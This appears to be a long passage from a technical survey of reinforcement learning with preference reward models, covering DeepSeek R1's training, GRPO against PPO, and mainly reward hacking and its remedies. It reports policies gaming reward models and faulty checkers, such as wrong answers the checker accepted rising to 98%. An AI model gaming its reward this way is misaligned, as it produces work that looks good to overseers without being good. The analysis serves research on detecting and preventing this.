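Most settings carried over from the first reinforcement learning stage, which used 32 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt. At that rate, the last 400 steps covered at most 12,800 prompts, some of which were reasoning problems. DeepSeek had collected 66,000 helpfulness prompts and 12,000 safety prompts for this training, so the policy was trained on at most about a sixth of them.

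The researchers lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 because higher values led to incoherent text at this stage. A lower temperature makes the policy choose its most likely tokens more often, so the reward model has to rank responses that are more alike within each group.

The KL penalty was probably too weak to protect against reward hacking. Its coefficient in the first stage was 0.001, a fortieth of that in DeepSeekMath. In the first gradient step on a batch, the penalty could therefore lower a sampled token's advantage by at most 0.001, while advantages are typically around 1. DeepSeek also replaced the reference policy with the current one every 400 steps, which let the policy keep drifting. In experiments by Ono and colleagues on far smaller models, the true reward collapsed at the same coefficient.

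DeepSeek also used loose clipping. It sampled 8,192 responses at a time, split them into 16 batches and took one gradient step on each, so the policy changed between sampling and the later steps. In the first stage, it set the clipping limit $\varepsilon$ to 10 instead of the usual 0.2, which allows probability ratios between −9 and 11. Ratios are never negative, so the lower limit had no effect, and the upper limit stopped an update only after a good response had become 11 times as likely. Guo and colleagues chose a high limit because lower ones cut off the gradient for many tokens and made the model worse.

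Guo and colleagues report that more steps with the preference reward may lead to reward hacking, so the main protection was to stop early. They write in their conclusion that, for tasks without a reliable reward, they used supervised training on human-annotated data and then only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

### How much the preference rewards contributed

In the final stage, the chat benchmark scores rose by 25.5 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 16.7 on Arena-Hard. Maths and most coding scores changed much less, although the Codeforces rating rose by 283 points. Accuracy on IFEval, which checks whether responses follow exact instructions, rose from 78.1% to 83.3%.

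This improvement can't all be attributed to the reward models. The stage began with 1,300 steps of rule-based training, and the preference rewards were added at the same time as the general prompts. The published results compare the model before and after the whole stage, with no checkpoint at step 1,300 and no run without the preference rewards.

From Dev1 to Dev2, GRPO with rule-based rewards raised the AlpacaEval 2.0 score by 5.7 points and lowered the Arena-Hard score by 3.8. If rule-based training had a similar effect in the final stage, most of the later gain came from the last 400 steps. It is impossible to say how much of that gain a different reward model would have produced on the same prompts.

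The Arena-Hard result also deserves less weight because V3 labelled the preference pairs using Arena-Hard's own judging prompt. The policy therefore trained on a reward that imitated one language model's verdicts, and the benchmark then used another language model to judge it in much the same way. Some of the improvement may be better adaptation to this kind of judge. Human votes are more independent evidence. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models, in the ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. This is evidence of the finished model's quality, but it doesn't show how much the final stage contributed.

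### Rising reward and falling performance

DeepSeek also published a run that went wrong, in the supplement to the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The policy trained with the helpfulness model for about 700 steps. Its reward rose while the share of Codeforces problems it solved at the first attempt fell. The reward axis runs from 3 to 5 and the Codeforces axis from 28% to 36%, so the share fell by at most about 8 percentage points, which would still be a large part of what the policy could solve at the start.

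The researchers attribute the failure to systematic biases or errors in the reward model. In their account, the policy learned to write responses that scored well but no longer matched what people want, and its performance on complex reasoning suffered. The Codeforces curve is direct evidence of the decline in reasoning, but Codeforces measures programming ability, so the curve can't show whether people liked the chat responses more or less. A policy can also lose a skill because nothing in the reward maintains it, even if the reward model is accurate on the prompts it scores.

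The Codeforces rating rose in the final version of R1. That training run mixed in reasoning problems with rule-based rewards and used the preference rewards for only 400 steps. Either difference could explain the better result.

### Other laboratories

Lambert says that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models (32 and 235 billion parameters) and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B followed the R1 recipe. He describes the recipe as ending with a mixed stage that uses verifiable rewards for reasoning problems and preference-trained reward models to refine general behaviour. We can't infer from the shared sequence of stages whether either company's reward models resembled DeepSeek's, or how long either company trained on them.

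### GRPO against other optimisers

These systems can't show whether GRPO was a better choice than another optimiser, because each company trained its final model only one way. Answering that question takes experiments that change the optimiser and keep the reward fixed. The earlier comparisons under learned reward models favoured RLOO and, more narrowly, GRPO over PPO.

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* shows that comparisons between PPO and GRPO can depend on PPO's $\lambda$ setting. On MATH, with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when $\lambda$ was 0.95, the default in most open-source software, but came close to GRPO when $\lambda$ was 1, where the critic supplies only a baseline. A researcher who kept the default would have overestimated GRPO's advantage. The remaining argument for GRPO was practical,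 since it needed no tuning of $\lambda$ and no memory for a critic.

The same supplement suggests another reason to prefer GRPO for long reasoning. PPO's KL penalty adds up over the tokens of a response, which may discourage the policy from reasoning at length.

In *BiasGRPO*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) compared GRPO with PPO under a learned reward for reducing social bias. To build the reward model, they arranged 2,930 sentences into 9,000 overlapping sets of four and had three commercial language models, in rotation, pick the most and least biased sentence in each set. These two picks settle five of the six pairwise comparisons within a set. The researchers used a ranking method related to Bradley-Terry to turn the picks into scores between 0 and 1, then trained a network with 0.1 billion parameters to predict the scores.

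The policy was Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft with no earlier preference training. PPO and GRPO used the same 20,999 prompts and the same reward model. A third method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy on preference pairs without a reward model, so its results reflect different data as well as a different algorithm. In a variant called online DPO, the policy generates the responses during training.

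| Benchmark | Before | DPO | Online DPO | PPO | GRPO, groups of 2 | GRPO, groups of 4 | GRPO, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD, toxicity (lower is better) | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, toxicity (lower is better) | 0.028 | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| BBQ, accuracy on ambiguous questions | 27.5% | 28.2% | 27.6% | 30.0% | 27.8% | 31.2% | 37.8% |
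| TruthfulQA, accuracy | 38.4% | 39.4% | 38.6% | 39.3% | 39.4% at most | 39.4% | 41.4% |

(With groups of two, the exact TruthfulQA figure was 38.7%.)

In Reddy and colleagues' main comparison, which used groups of four, GRPO beat PPO on all three bias benchmarks. The differences were statistically significant, with the largest p-value on BBQ ($p = 0.0017$). The tests account only for variation between prompts, so a second training run could have produced a different result. GRPO and PPO were effectively tied on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions.

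The result depends heavily on group size. With groups of two, GRPO was only slightly better than PPO on toxicity and worse on BBQ. Normalising within a group of two also discards the size of the gap between the two scores. Reddy and colleagues conclude that normalising over a varied enough group is the main reason for GRPO's success.

Another explanation is that larger groups provide more data. All methods made three passes over the prompts, so with one response per prompt, PPO would have learned from about 63,000 responses in total, and GRPO with groups of four from about 252,000. A fairer test would give every method the same number of responses.

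PPO's critic also seems to have learned very little. Its loss fell only from 0.25 to 0.21 during training, which Reddy and colleagues take as a sign that critics work poorly with subjective rewards. But the rewards had a standard deviation of about 0.17 at the start. If the loss is an ordinary squared error and the KL penalty was small, a critic that always predicted the average reward would have had a loss of about 0.03 (0.17 squared). The critic may therefore have done worse than a constant prediction, and better tuning could have narrowed the gap.

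The choice of reward model also affected the results. When Reddy and colleagues replaced theirs with an existing one trained on human annotations, GRPO's toxicity score on BOLD was 0.022, the same as DPO's, and its lead over PPO on that benchmark shrank by more than half.

Some of the trained model's responses look like side effects of a reward that measures only bias. When asked to fill a blank with "he/she", the GRPO model wrote "the activist" instead. Reddy and colleagues defend this as a way to avoid assuming a gender, and point out that accuracy on TruthfulQA did not fall. But TruthfulQA is a multiple-choice test, so it can't show whether a model has become worse at following instructions when it writes its own text.

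Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. GRPO again had the lowest toxicity, with 0.013 on BOLD against 0.017 for PPO. But it did worst on BBQ, where it lowered accuracy from 48.7% before training to 47.2%, while PPO left accuracy almost unchanged. They suspect that the training data contained too few prompts resembling BBQ questions. That could explain why no method improved accuracy, but not why GRPO reduced it the most. GRPO changed this model's scores more than PPO did on all three bias benchmarks, improving two and worsening one. This suggests that the same reward had a stronger effect under GRPO, more than a more accurate one.

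## What happens when the policy is trained for longer

A scoring error on a single response does little harm. But over a long run the policy writes thousands of similar responses, and GRPO reinforces any feature that reliably raises their scores above the rest of their group, whether or not it makes them better. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high score usually indicates real quality early in training, but the policy later drifts towards kinds of response on which the reward model is unreliable and superficial features dominate the score.

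### How a flaw spreads through the groups

Suppose the reward model gives a small bonus to any reply with a certain stock opening, and the 16 replies in a group are otherwise equally good. The advantages then depend only on how many replies have the opening:

| Replies with the opening | Advantage with it | Advantage without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 of 16 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
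| 15 of 16 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 of 16 | 0 | – |

The size of the bonus doesn't matter here, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. While the opening is rare, each reply that has it gets a large advantage, so it becomes more common. Once all 16 replies have it, the bonus raises the group's mean by the same amount as each reply's reward, so it no longer gives any reply an advantage. But nothing makes the opening less common either, since GRPO compares the replies only with each other. If the policy then writes one reply without the opening, that reply gets an advantage of −3.87, the lowest possible in a group of 16.

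PPO has much the same weakness, because its critic learns to predict the bonus. In both cases, the average reward that developers monitor has risen by the full bonus, which looks like progress.

A flaw that every reply shares doesn't stop the policy from learning other things, including more flaws.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a large open-weight language model, gives an equation for this spread, inspired by population genetics. Let $p$ be the share of responses with some behaviour, and let $g$ be how much higher their average reward is than that of the other responses, in units of the group's standard deviation. The average advantage is then $g(1-p)$ with the behaviour and $-gp$ without it. Weighted by how common each kind of response is, the two pushes are equally large, at $gp(1-p)$, and both favour the behaviour. Its log-odds $L = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ therefore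 change at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2c\,g\,p(1-p),$$

where $t$ counts batches and $c$ is a constant that describes how fast the training recipe learns.

The behaviour grows if $g$ is positive, shrinks if it is negative, and stays where it was if it is close to zero. Growth is slow at first. If a flaw starts at 1% and $g$ stays the same, the rise from 1% to 2% takes 48% of the time needed to reach 50%, while the rise from 10% to 50% takes only 12%. A flaw can therefore look negligible for most of a run and then seem to appear suddenly. Removing a flaw once it is common is also slow. If developers reverse the sign of $g$ when the flaw is at 99%, the fall to 50% takes as long as the rise from 1% to 50% did.

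Reflection AI estimated $c$ from one run and used it to predict how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The correlation with the actual gains was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simpler prediction based on the starting policy's best results in several attempts. The behaviour equation also correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. These rewards came from language-model judges and checking programs rather than a Bradley-Terry model, but the equation depends only on the scores, whatever their source.

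Exploits can also take over when the reward comes from a faulty checker. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), 20 rounds of GRPO raised the share of responses that the checker accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were actually correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Wrong answers rose from 56% of the accepted responses to 98%. The policy already exploited the checker often at the start, which helps explain why 320 sampled responses were enough to cause this shift.

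### The curves of Gao and colleagues

The standard way to measure reward hacking comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge responses throughout many training runs would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of those to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy with PPO on the scores from one of these smaller models and tracked how the gold score changed.

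The gold score rose and then fell, while the small model's score continued to rise. A simple formula fitted the gold score in the reinforcement learning runs:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}.$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score, and $d$ measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the initial policy $\pi_{\text{init}}$. The constant $\alpha$ describes how much the gold score gains from moving away, and $\beta$ how quickly those gains turn into losses. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at

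$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*.$$

With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gain peaks at 1.8 when $d = 4.5$. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.3 raises the peak gain to 3.1, at $d = 10.3$. In the experiments, $\alpha$ was almost the same for all sizes of reward model and $\beta$ fell steadily as they grew, so with a larger reward model the policy could train for longer and reach a higher peak. The formula also implies that the gain falls back to zero once $d$ reaches 2.7 times its value at the peak. Without a KL penalty, $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so a run that peaked at step 100 would lose all its gain by about step 270.

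The fall after the peak contains information about the reward model's errors. If the score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high scores would select partly for noise, but the true reward would still go up. It would gain a fixed fraction of the score's increase:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

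Gao and colleagues attribute an actual decline in quality mainly to responses unlike any in the training data, for which the features the reward model relies on no longer indicate quality. They give answer length as an example of such a feature.

Later experiments have mostly confirmed the shape of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of the gold score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the gold-model design with GRPO, using groups of eight and up to 1,200 steps. The judges had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and scored each response from 0 to 9 without writing any reasoning. By the end of training, every policy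 trained with these judges was hacking its judge. Larger judges delayed the decline and raised the peak, much as larger reward models had in 2022.

The 2022 experiments left open how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2qM)\}}.$$

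In this formula, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward, $K$ the maximum KL divergence allowed for the policy, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $q$ the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because the best of $n$ independent, normally distributed rewards is on average about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean, and $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ responses.

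The limit suggests letting the policy move further as the data grow, but only in proportion to the logarithm of $M$. It also implies steeply diminishing returns from more data. When the data are the limiting factor, squaring the number of comparisons raises the possible gain by a factor of only about 1.4.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, so the exact form is less certain than the diminishing returns. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy rather than training one. The result may not carry over directly to reinforcement learning, which used far more KL divergence than selection did to reach the same score in the 2022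 experiments.

### Two hundred steps with two Bradley-Terry reward models

Gold-model experiments use a network in place of human raters, and many train small policies. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had already been through post-training, on tasks where developers might want a preference reward model. Training ran for 200 steps, each with 32 prompts and 16 responses per prompt. The advantage was the score minus the group's mean, without division by the standard deviation.

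In the first task, the policy wrote the next reply in a counselling conversation. The reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. The researchers measured quality with MindEval, in which the policy talks to 50 simulated patients and a language model rates each conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. In the second task, the policy wrote short stories. The reward came from an 8-billion-parameter model trained on people's preferences between stories, and the researchers measured quality with a creative writing benchmark scored from 0 to 100.

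Both reward models' scores rose throughout training, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and had fallen to 3.37 by step 200, and the writing benchmark score fell from 58.9 to 54.8. About half of the MindEval decline came from one of its five criteria, which covers whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and templates.

The text had become repetitive. At the start, almost no counselling replies opened with "Okay", and by the end about 60% did. Almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. Neither word is a fault in a single response, and a reward model that scores responses one at a time cannot detect repetition across them.

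The habits also appeared in the policy's reasoning, which the reward model does not score. The share of reasoning texts that named the source of the story prompts, an online forum, rose from 1% to 59%. Baldo and colleagues point out that the reasoning is part of the context for the final response, so patterns can transfer between them. GRPO's shared advantage may contribute, since it reinforces every token that came before a high-scoring story, including irrelevant ones.

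In a multi-turn version of the counselling task, the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. The reward model scored each reply with the earlier ones as context, so it could detect repetition. The MindEval score still rose and then fell, while the reward model's score kept increasing.

### Penalties written during training

The remedy, which the researchers call Dynalize, keeps the reward model but subtracts penalties for habits that appear during the run:

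$$r_t(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \sum_{j \in B_t} h_j(x,y).$$

$B_t$ is the list of penalties active at step $t$, $h_j$ is 1 if the response shows behaviour $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A penalised behaviour therefore no longer increases the total reward if its bonus from the reward model is less than 0.5.

Every five steps, a large language model (GLM 5.2) reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for faults in those with positive advantages. It can add one penalty at a time, with evidence from at least two groups. Another check rejects any penalty that overlaps with existing ones. A smaller model tests every new response against the whole list. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled responses triggers it. Training continues while GLM 5.2 writes the penalties.

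The counselling run produced 20 penalties, including one from step 37 for asking several questions at once. Replies opening with "Okay" became more common, just as they had without penalties, until the list included a penalty that covered such openings. The story run produced 15 penalties, including one for plots that escalate to a cosmic scale.

| | Reward model only | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
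| MindEval, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| MindEval, step 200 | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Story benchmark, best checkpoint | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Story benchmark, step 200 | 54.8 | 60.5 |

The policies trained with penalties had slightly lower reward-model scores (0.92 against 1.00 for counselling and 10.93 against 12.19 for stories) but did better on both benchmarks.

The size of the improvement is uncertain, partly because all the judges were language models and the patients were simulated. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the benchmarks, but its own preferences do not explain the result, because two other language models rated the same counselling conversations and found similar or larger late-training gaps (0.46 and 0.64 points, against 0.45 for GLM 5.2). The benchmark also partly measures what the penalties target, and the criterion for natural, unformulaic replies improved by far the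 most, by 1.14 points. The other four criteria improved by between 0.19 and 0.35 points, which is better evidence that the counselling itself improved.

Penalties also work through the group baseline, so they have to be added before a flaw becomes nearly universal. If all 16 responses in a group share the flaw, a 0.5 penalty lowers every score equally and changes no advantage. When 60% of responses have the flaw, a group almost always contains responses with and without it, but when 99% have it, the whole group is flawed 85% of the time and the penalty has no effect. Penalties made common behaviours rarer, but these behaviours tended to persist at low rates, as Reflection AI's equation would predict.

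The method's main drawback is that it needs a judge call for every response. It also can't act on a flaw until the flaw is common enough to appear in a small sample, and it depends on a language model to recognise it as a flaw.

### The KL penalty

In the 2022 experiments, the KL penalty worked like early stopping. It made the policy settle closer to the starting policy but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from it. The penalty also increased the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their PPO settings.

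Because GRPO puts the penalty in the loss, the penalty still acts when a whole group shares a flaw and all the advantages are zero. However, at the usual settings it affects an overused token much less than the advantages that made the token common.

In their GRPO experiments with non-reasoning judges, Liu and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty did not prevent reward hacking. A much stronger penalty has its own drawback, because it keeps the policy's behaviour close to the reference policy's. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), raising $\beta$ to 0.3 in an experiment with a checker lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Training had been making the policy exploit the checker less than the base model did, and the penalty undid this. A KL penalty helps only if the reference policy behaves better than the policy training would produce without the penalty.

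Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose penalising large policy gradients. If a tiny change to a response makes its score jump, the jump is probably an error, since true quality rarely changes so abruptly. They subtract a multiple of the squared length of the policy gradient from the objective, which steers training away from sharp peaks in the score. When they trained a small model on maths problems with a language-model judge, the gradient grew just as the true reward collapsed, and the penalty prevented the collapse. They report that the gradient penalty did better than a KL penalty in a range of experiments, including RLHF with a learned reward model.

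Each update needs a second gradient calculation. The theory assumes continuous actions, which text doesn't have. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the theory also does not rule out flat regions where the score is wrong. A steady preference for longer answers could be such an error, because the score would change gradually with length.

### Early stopping

Stopping early needs no extra networks or changes to the algorithm, and DeepSeek relied on it when it limited R1's preference rewards to 400 steps. Choosing the step is difficult because it requires human judgements or an independent benchmark at many checkpoints. The formula for the gold score could in principle predict the peak, but fitting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ requires measurements of true quality.

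Stopping training at the right moment would have avoided most of the damage in the counselling experiment. At step 200, the runs with and without penalties were 0.43 points apart on MindEval, and an ideal choice of checkpoint would have recovered 0.32 of those points. But the policy had already picked up some formulaic habits by that checkpoint, scoring 3.29 for natural communication, compared with 3.66 late in the run with penalties. Early stopping also prevents the policy from learning more from the reward model's correct judgements.

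### Reward-model ensembles

An ensemble scores each response with several separately trained reward models and penalises responses on which their scores disagree. Suppose three models score an ordinary good response 2, 2 and 2, and a response with an odd flaw 5, 1 and 1. The flawed response has the higher average, at about 2.3, but ranking by the lowest score correctly places it below the good one.

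Taking the minimum across Bradley-Terry models needs care because preference labels don't determine each model's offset. If one model's scores on a prompt are all 10 points lower than the others', its score is always the minimum, and the ensemble is no better than that one model. Subtracting each model's group mean from its scores before combining them would solve this.

Ono and colleagues summarise two earlier studies. Coste and colleagues found in 2024 that ensembles reduce reward hacking in the gold-model setup. Eisenstein and colleagues, also in 2024, found that policies still exploit a misleading feature if all members of the ensemble reward it. This is likely when the models were trained on the same labels. For example, if the labels favour long answers, three models trained on them will probably all score a padded answer highly.

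Ensembles also take a lot of compute in GRPO. Five reward models require five training runs and five scores for every response in every group. Ono and colleagues mention a design that takes less compute, in which each member is a small set of added weights on one shared network. But sharing most of the network may make the members' errors more alike.

### Retraining on fresh responses

Retraining the reward model on newly labelled responses from the current policy deals with the cause most directly. Gao and colleagues use their formula to estimate the benefit. If $k$ rounds of retraining divide the distance $d$ into equal parts, and each round starts a fresh curve with the same constants, the total gain is

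$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta \log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta \log k).$$

The benefit over a single round is $\beta d \log k$. The formula also makes the highest possible gain $k$ times as large. This growth can't continue indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues say the formula must fail beyond some number of rounds.

Baldo and colleagues also tried a way of retraining the reward model that takes fewer resources. From the counselling run, they built about 15,000 new pairs, each matching a high-scoring response that triggered no penalties with a response to the same prompt that triggered at least one. They added these to the original set of roughly 30,000 and trained a new reward model. When they trained a policy on its scores, the MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. The proposer found mostly different flaws, so the new pairs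 seem to have corrected the old biases but left others that the policy could exploit.

The reward model's accuracy on its test set was 78.5% before retraining and 78.6% after, so it did not reveal the model's flaws. In its simplest form, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ law predicts that increasing the data from 30,000 to 45,000 pairs would make the gain only 2% larger, although pairs aimed at known flaws might help more than average ones.

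This is weak evidence against retraining in general, because the new pairs contained no new human judgements and the old reward model's scores helped to select the preferred responses. The new reward model also stayed fixed for the whole of the next run, so the policy had just as long to learn to exploit that model's errors.

Every two weeks, Reflection AI collected new human judgements on responses from its latest checkpoints to 200 to 300 prompts, with five people judging each pair. It used these judgements to recalibrate a language-model judge, and a similar model supplied the reward. People's priorities shifted as the policy improved. With early checkpoints, their preferences depended most on whether a response covered everything the user had asked for. Later, it mattered more that the response stayed focused. A reward model trained only on the early comparisons would have kept rewarding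 coverage after it had stopped being people's main concern.

Even so, the first version of the training recipe peaked early and collapsed, and the second levelled off. The final version, which had stronger judges, better comparison responses and penalties for specific hacks, improved throughout the run. With so many changes, it is impossible to say how much the fresh labels contributed to the policy's improvement. They did show that the automatic evaluation was still accurate. It predicted that people would prefer the model's responses 56.5% of the time over those of GLM 5.2, and human raters preferred them 56.3% of the time.

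## Reward models that compare or reason instead of giving one number

GRPO uses scores only to compare responses to the same prompt, but a scalar reward model processes each response separately, so it doesn't directly compare even two responses that differ by one wrong word. Several newer reward models process the responses together or generate reasoning before judging them. Another method keeps the scalar model but uses only the order of its scores.

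### Ranking a whole group at once

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *GRRM* that language models judging machine translations one at a time often give the top score to several of clearly different quality. A group whose scores are all equal gives GRPO no learning signal. A Bradley-Terry model almost never gives exact ties, but it can still rank similar responses in the wrong order.

The Group Relative Reward Model (GRRM) reads the source text and all the candidate translations in one prompt. It writes a comparison, ranks the translations, and then gives each one a score that must agree with the ranking. These scores are comparable only within a group, which is sufficient because GRPO normalises them within each group as usual.

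GRRM started as a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It first learned to imitate comparisons that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written for about 18,800 Chinese–English examples, with two to four candidates each. In the reinforcement learning that followed, its reward was the fraction of pairs it ordered correctly. If it swaps two adjacent candidates in a ranking of four, it still orders five of the six pairs correctly and receives a reward of 0.83.

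The table gives the average ranking accuracy over five sets of human-rated translations, and the accuracy on a harder set full of idioms and slang, in which each item pairs an expert's translation with a machine's.

| Reward model | Reads candidates | Five ordinary sets | Harder set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Separately | 57.2% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Together | 66.4% | 88.9% |
| Trained 7B judge, written scores | Separately | 50.6% | 38.4% |
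| Trained 7B Bradley-Terry model | Separately | 62.8% | 58.8% |
| GRRM, 7B | Together | 62.5% | 73.9% |

Reading the candidates together helps a judge that writes its scores. But GRRM beat the Bradley-Terry model only on the harder set and was no better on ordinary translations. The measure counts a tie as an error when people rated one translation higher, which probably explains how a judge can score 38%, below chance, when choosing between two translations.

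Yang and colleagues then used each 7B reward model to train a translation policy with GRPO. A language-model judge scored translations from English into seven other languages. The policy scored 65.7 before this training, 83.9 after training with GRRM, 64.9 with the Bradley-Terry model and 8.2 with separately written scores. The policies trained with the Bradley-Terry model and with separately written scores had learned to answer in English when the prompt asked for another language. A simple language detector would catch this, so the gap exaggerates the benefit of comparing candidates. From Chinese into English, where answering in English is correct, the policy trained with GRRM scored only one point higher than the one trained with the Bradley-Terry model (89.9 against 88.9).

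GRRM may rank less accurately when a group is much larger than those in its training data. It can also give a high score to the best of several bad translations, although GRPO would reinforce that translation under any reward model that ranked it first.

### Keeping only the order of the scores

Group Preference Reward Shaping (GPRS), from Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models via Group Preference Reward Shaping*, needs no new reward model. It takes the scalar scores $r_i$ and computes the share of the group that each response equals or beats:

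$$B_i = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} \mathbf{1}[\,r_i \ge r_j\,], \qquad A_i = B_i - \bar B,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $\bar B$ is the group's mean. Applied to three groups from earlier sections, this gives:

| Scores | Advantages, GRPO | Advantages, GPRS |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 0.4, −0.3, 0.7 | +1.29, −0.18, −1.47, +0.37 | +0.38, −0.13, −0.38, +0.13 |
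| 8, 4, 4, 20 | −0.15, −0.76, −0.76, +1.68 | +0.06, −0.19, −0.19, +0.31 |
| 0.50, 0.51, 0.49, 0.50 | 0, +1.41, −1.41, 0 | +0.06, +0.31, −0.44, +0.06 |

In the second group, the good response that scored 8 now has a positive advantage, because the spurious score of 20 counts as one win however large it is. Near-ties are as much of a problem as before, because a lead of 0.01 also counts as one win, so the third group still produces a full-sized update.

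Zhu and colleagues compared GPRS with GRPO and with REINFORCE++, which normalises rewards over the whole batch. They measured how often each trained policy beat the supervised model it started from, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Task and policy | REINFORCE++ | GRPO | GPRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Llama 3 8B | 51.1% | 52.5% | 59.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 65.6% | 57.6% | 66.5% |
| Dialogue, Llama 3 8B | 65.4% | 55.1% | 65.7% |
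| Dialogue, Pythia 2.8B | 55.5% | 56.0% | 64.3% |

GPRS beat GRPO in all four settings, but in two of them it led REINFORCE++ by less than one point. Its results also varied less across reward model sizes, which ranged from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Under the other two methods, the policy raised its scores by writing long and repetitive responses.

Some of this stability may come from the KL penalty. Advantages under GPRS have a standard deviation of about 0.29, compared with 1 under GRPO, so the same $\beta$ makes the penalty about 3.5 times as strong relative to the advantages. A fair test would compare the two methods at several values of $\beta$.

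### Preferences that form a cycle

A single score per response can't represent a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A. The General Preference Model can, because it gives each response a position instead of a score. In its simplest form, every response is a point on a circle at some angle $\varphi$, and the strength of the preference for response $i$ over response $j$ is

$$s(i,j) = \sin(\varphi_i - \varphi_j), \qquad P(i \succ j) = \sigma\big(\lambda\, s(i,j)\big),$$

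where $\lambda$ is a positive weight. If A is at 0°, B at 240° and C at 120°, each one beats the next with a strength of 0.87. With $\lambda = 1$, that is a 70% chance.

To get advantages for GRPO, one can average each response's strength against the rest of its group. In a group with one each of A, B and C, all three averages are zero. With two copies of A, one B and one C, the averages are 0 for A, −0.29 for B and +0.29 for C. C does best because it beats the most common response. Once C became common, B would do best, so the policy could keep cycling through the three responses.

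*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses three such planes, so each response has six coordinates. On the paper's training data, the planes roughly separate helpfulness from verbosity, factual accuracy from fluency, and safety from directness. The method, GPRL, averages and normalises the strengths within each plane, then adds the three results using weights that depend on the prompt. In a group of eight, no plane's normalised advantage can exceed 2.65, so a flaw that raises the score in only one plane has limited influence. But normalising also gives a plane in which the responses barely differ the same spread as the others, so the problem with near-ties can now occur three times per group.

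GPRL also monitors each plane's share of the variance between responses. If these shares move too far from their starting values, a controller reduces the weight of the planes whose shares have grown and raises the KL coefficient.

Starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, GPRL reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 after three epochs. GRPO with a Bradley-Terry model of the same size, trained on the same preferences, reached 41.9%. GPRL also scored higher on MT-Bench (8.33 to 7.69) and WildBench (38.0 to 35.4). The gap would be smaller if each method were scored at its best checkpoint, since the GRPO run peaked before the third epoch. The main results come from one starting policy and one preference dataset, with language models as judges.

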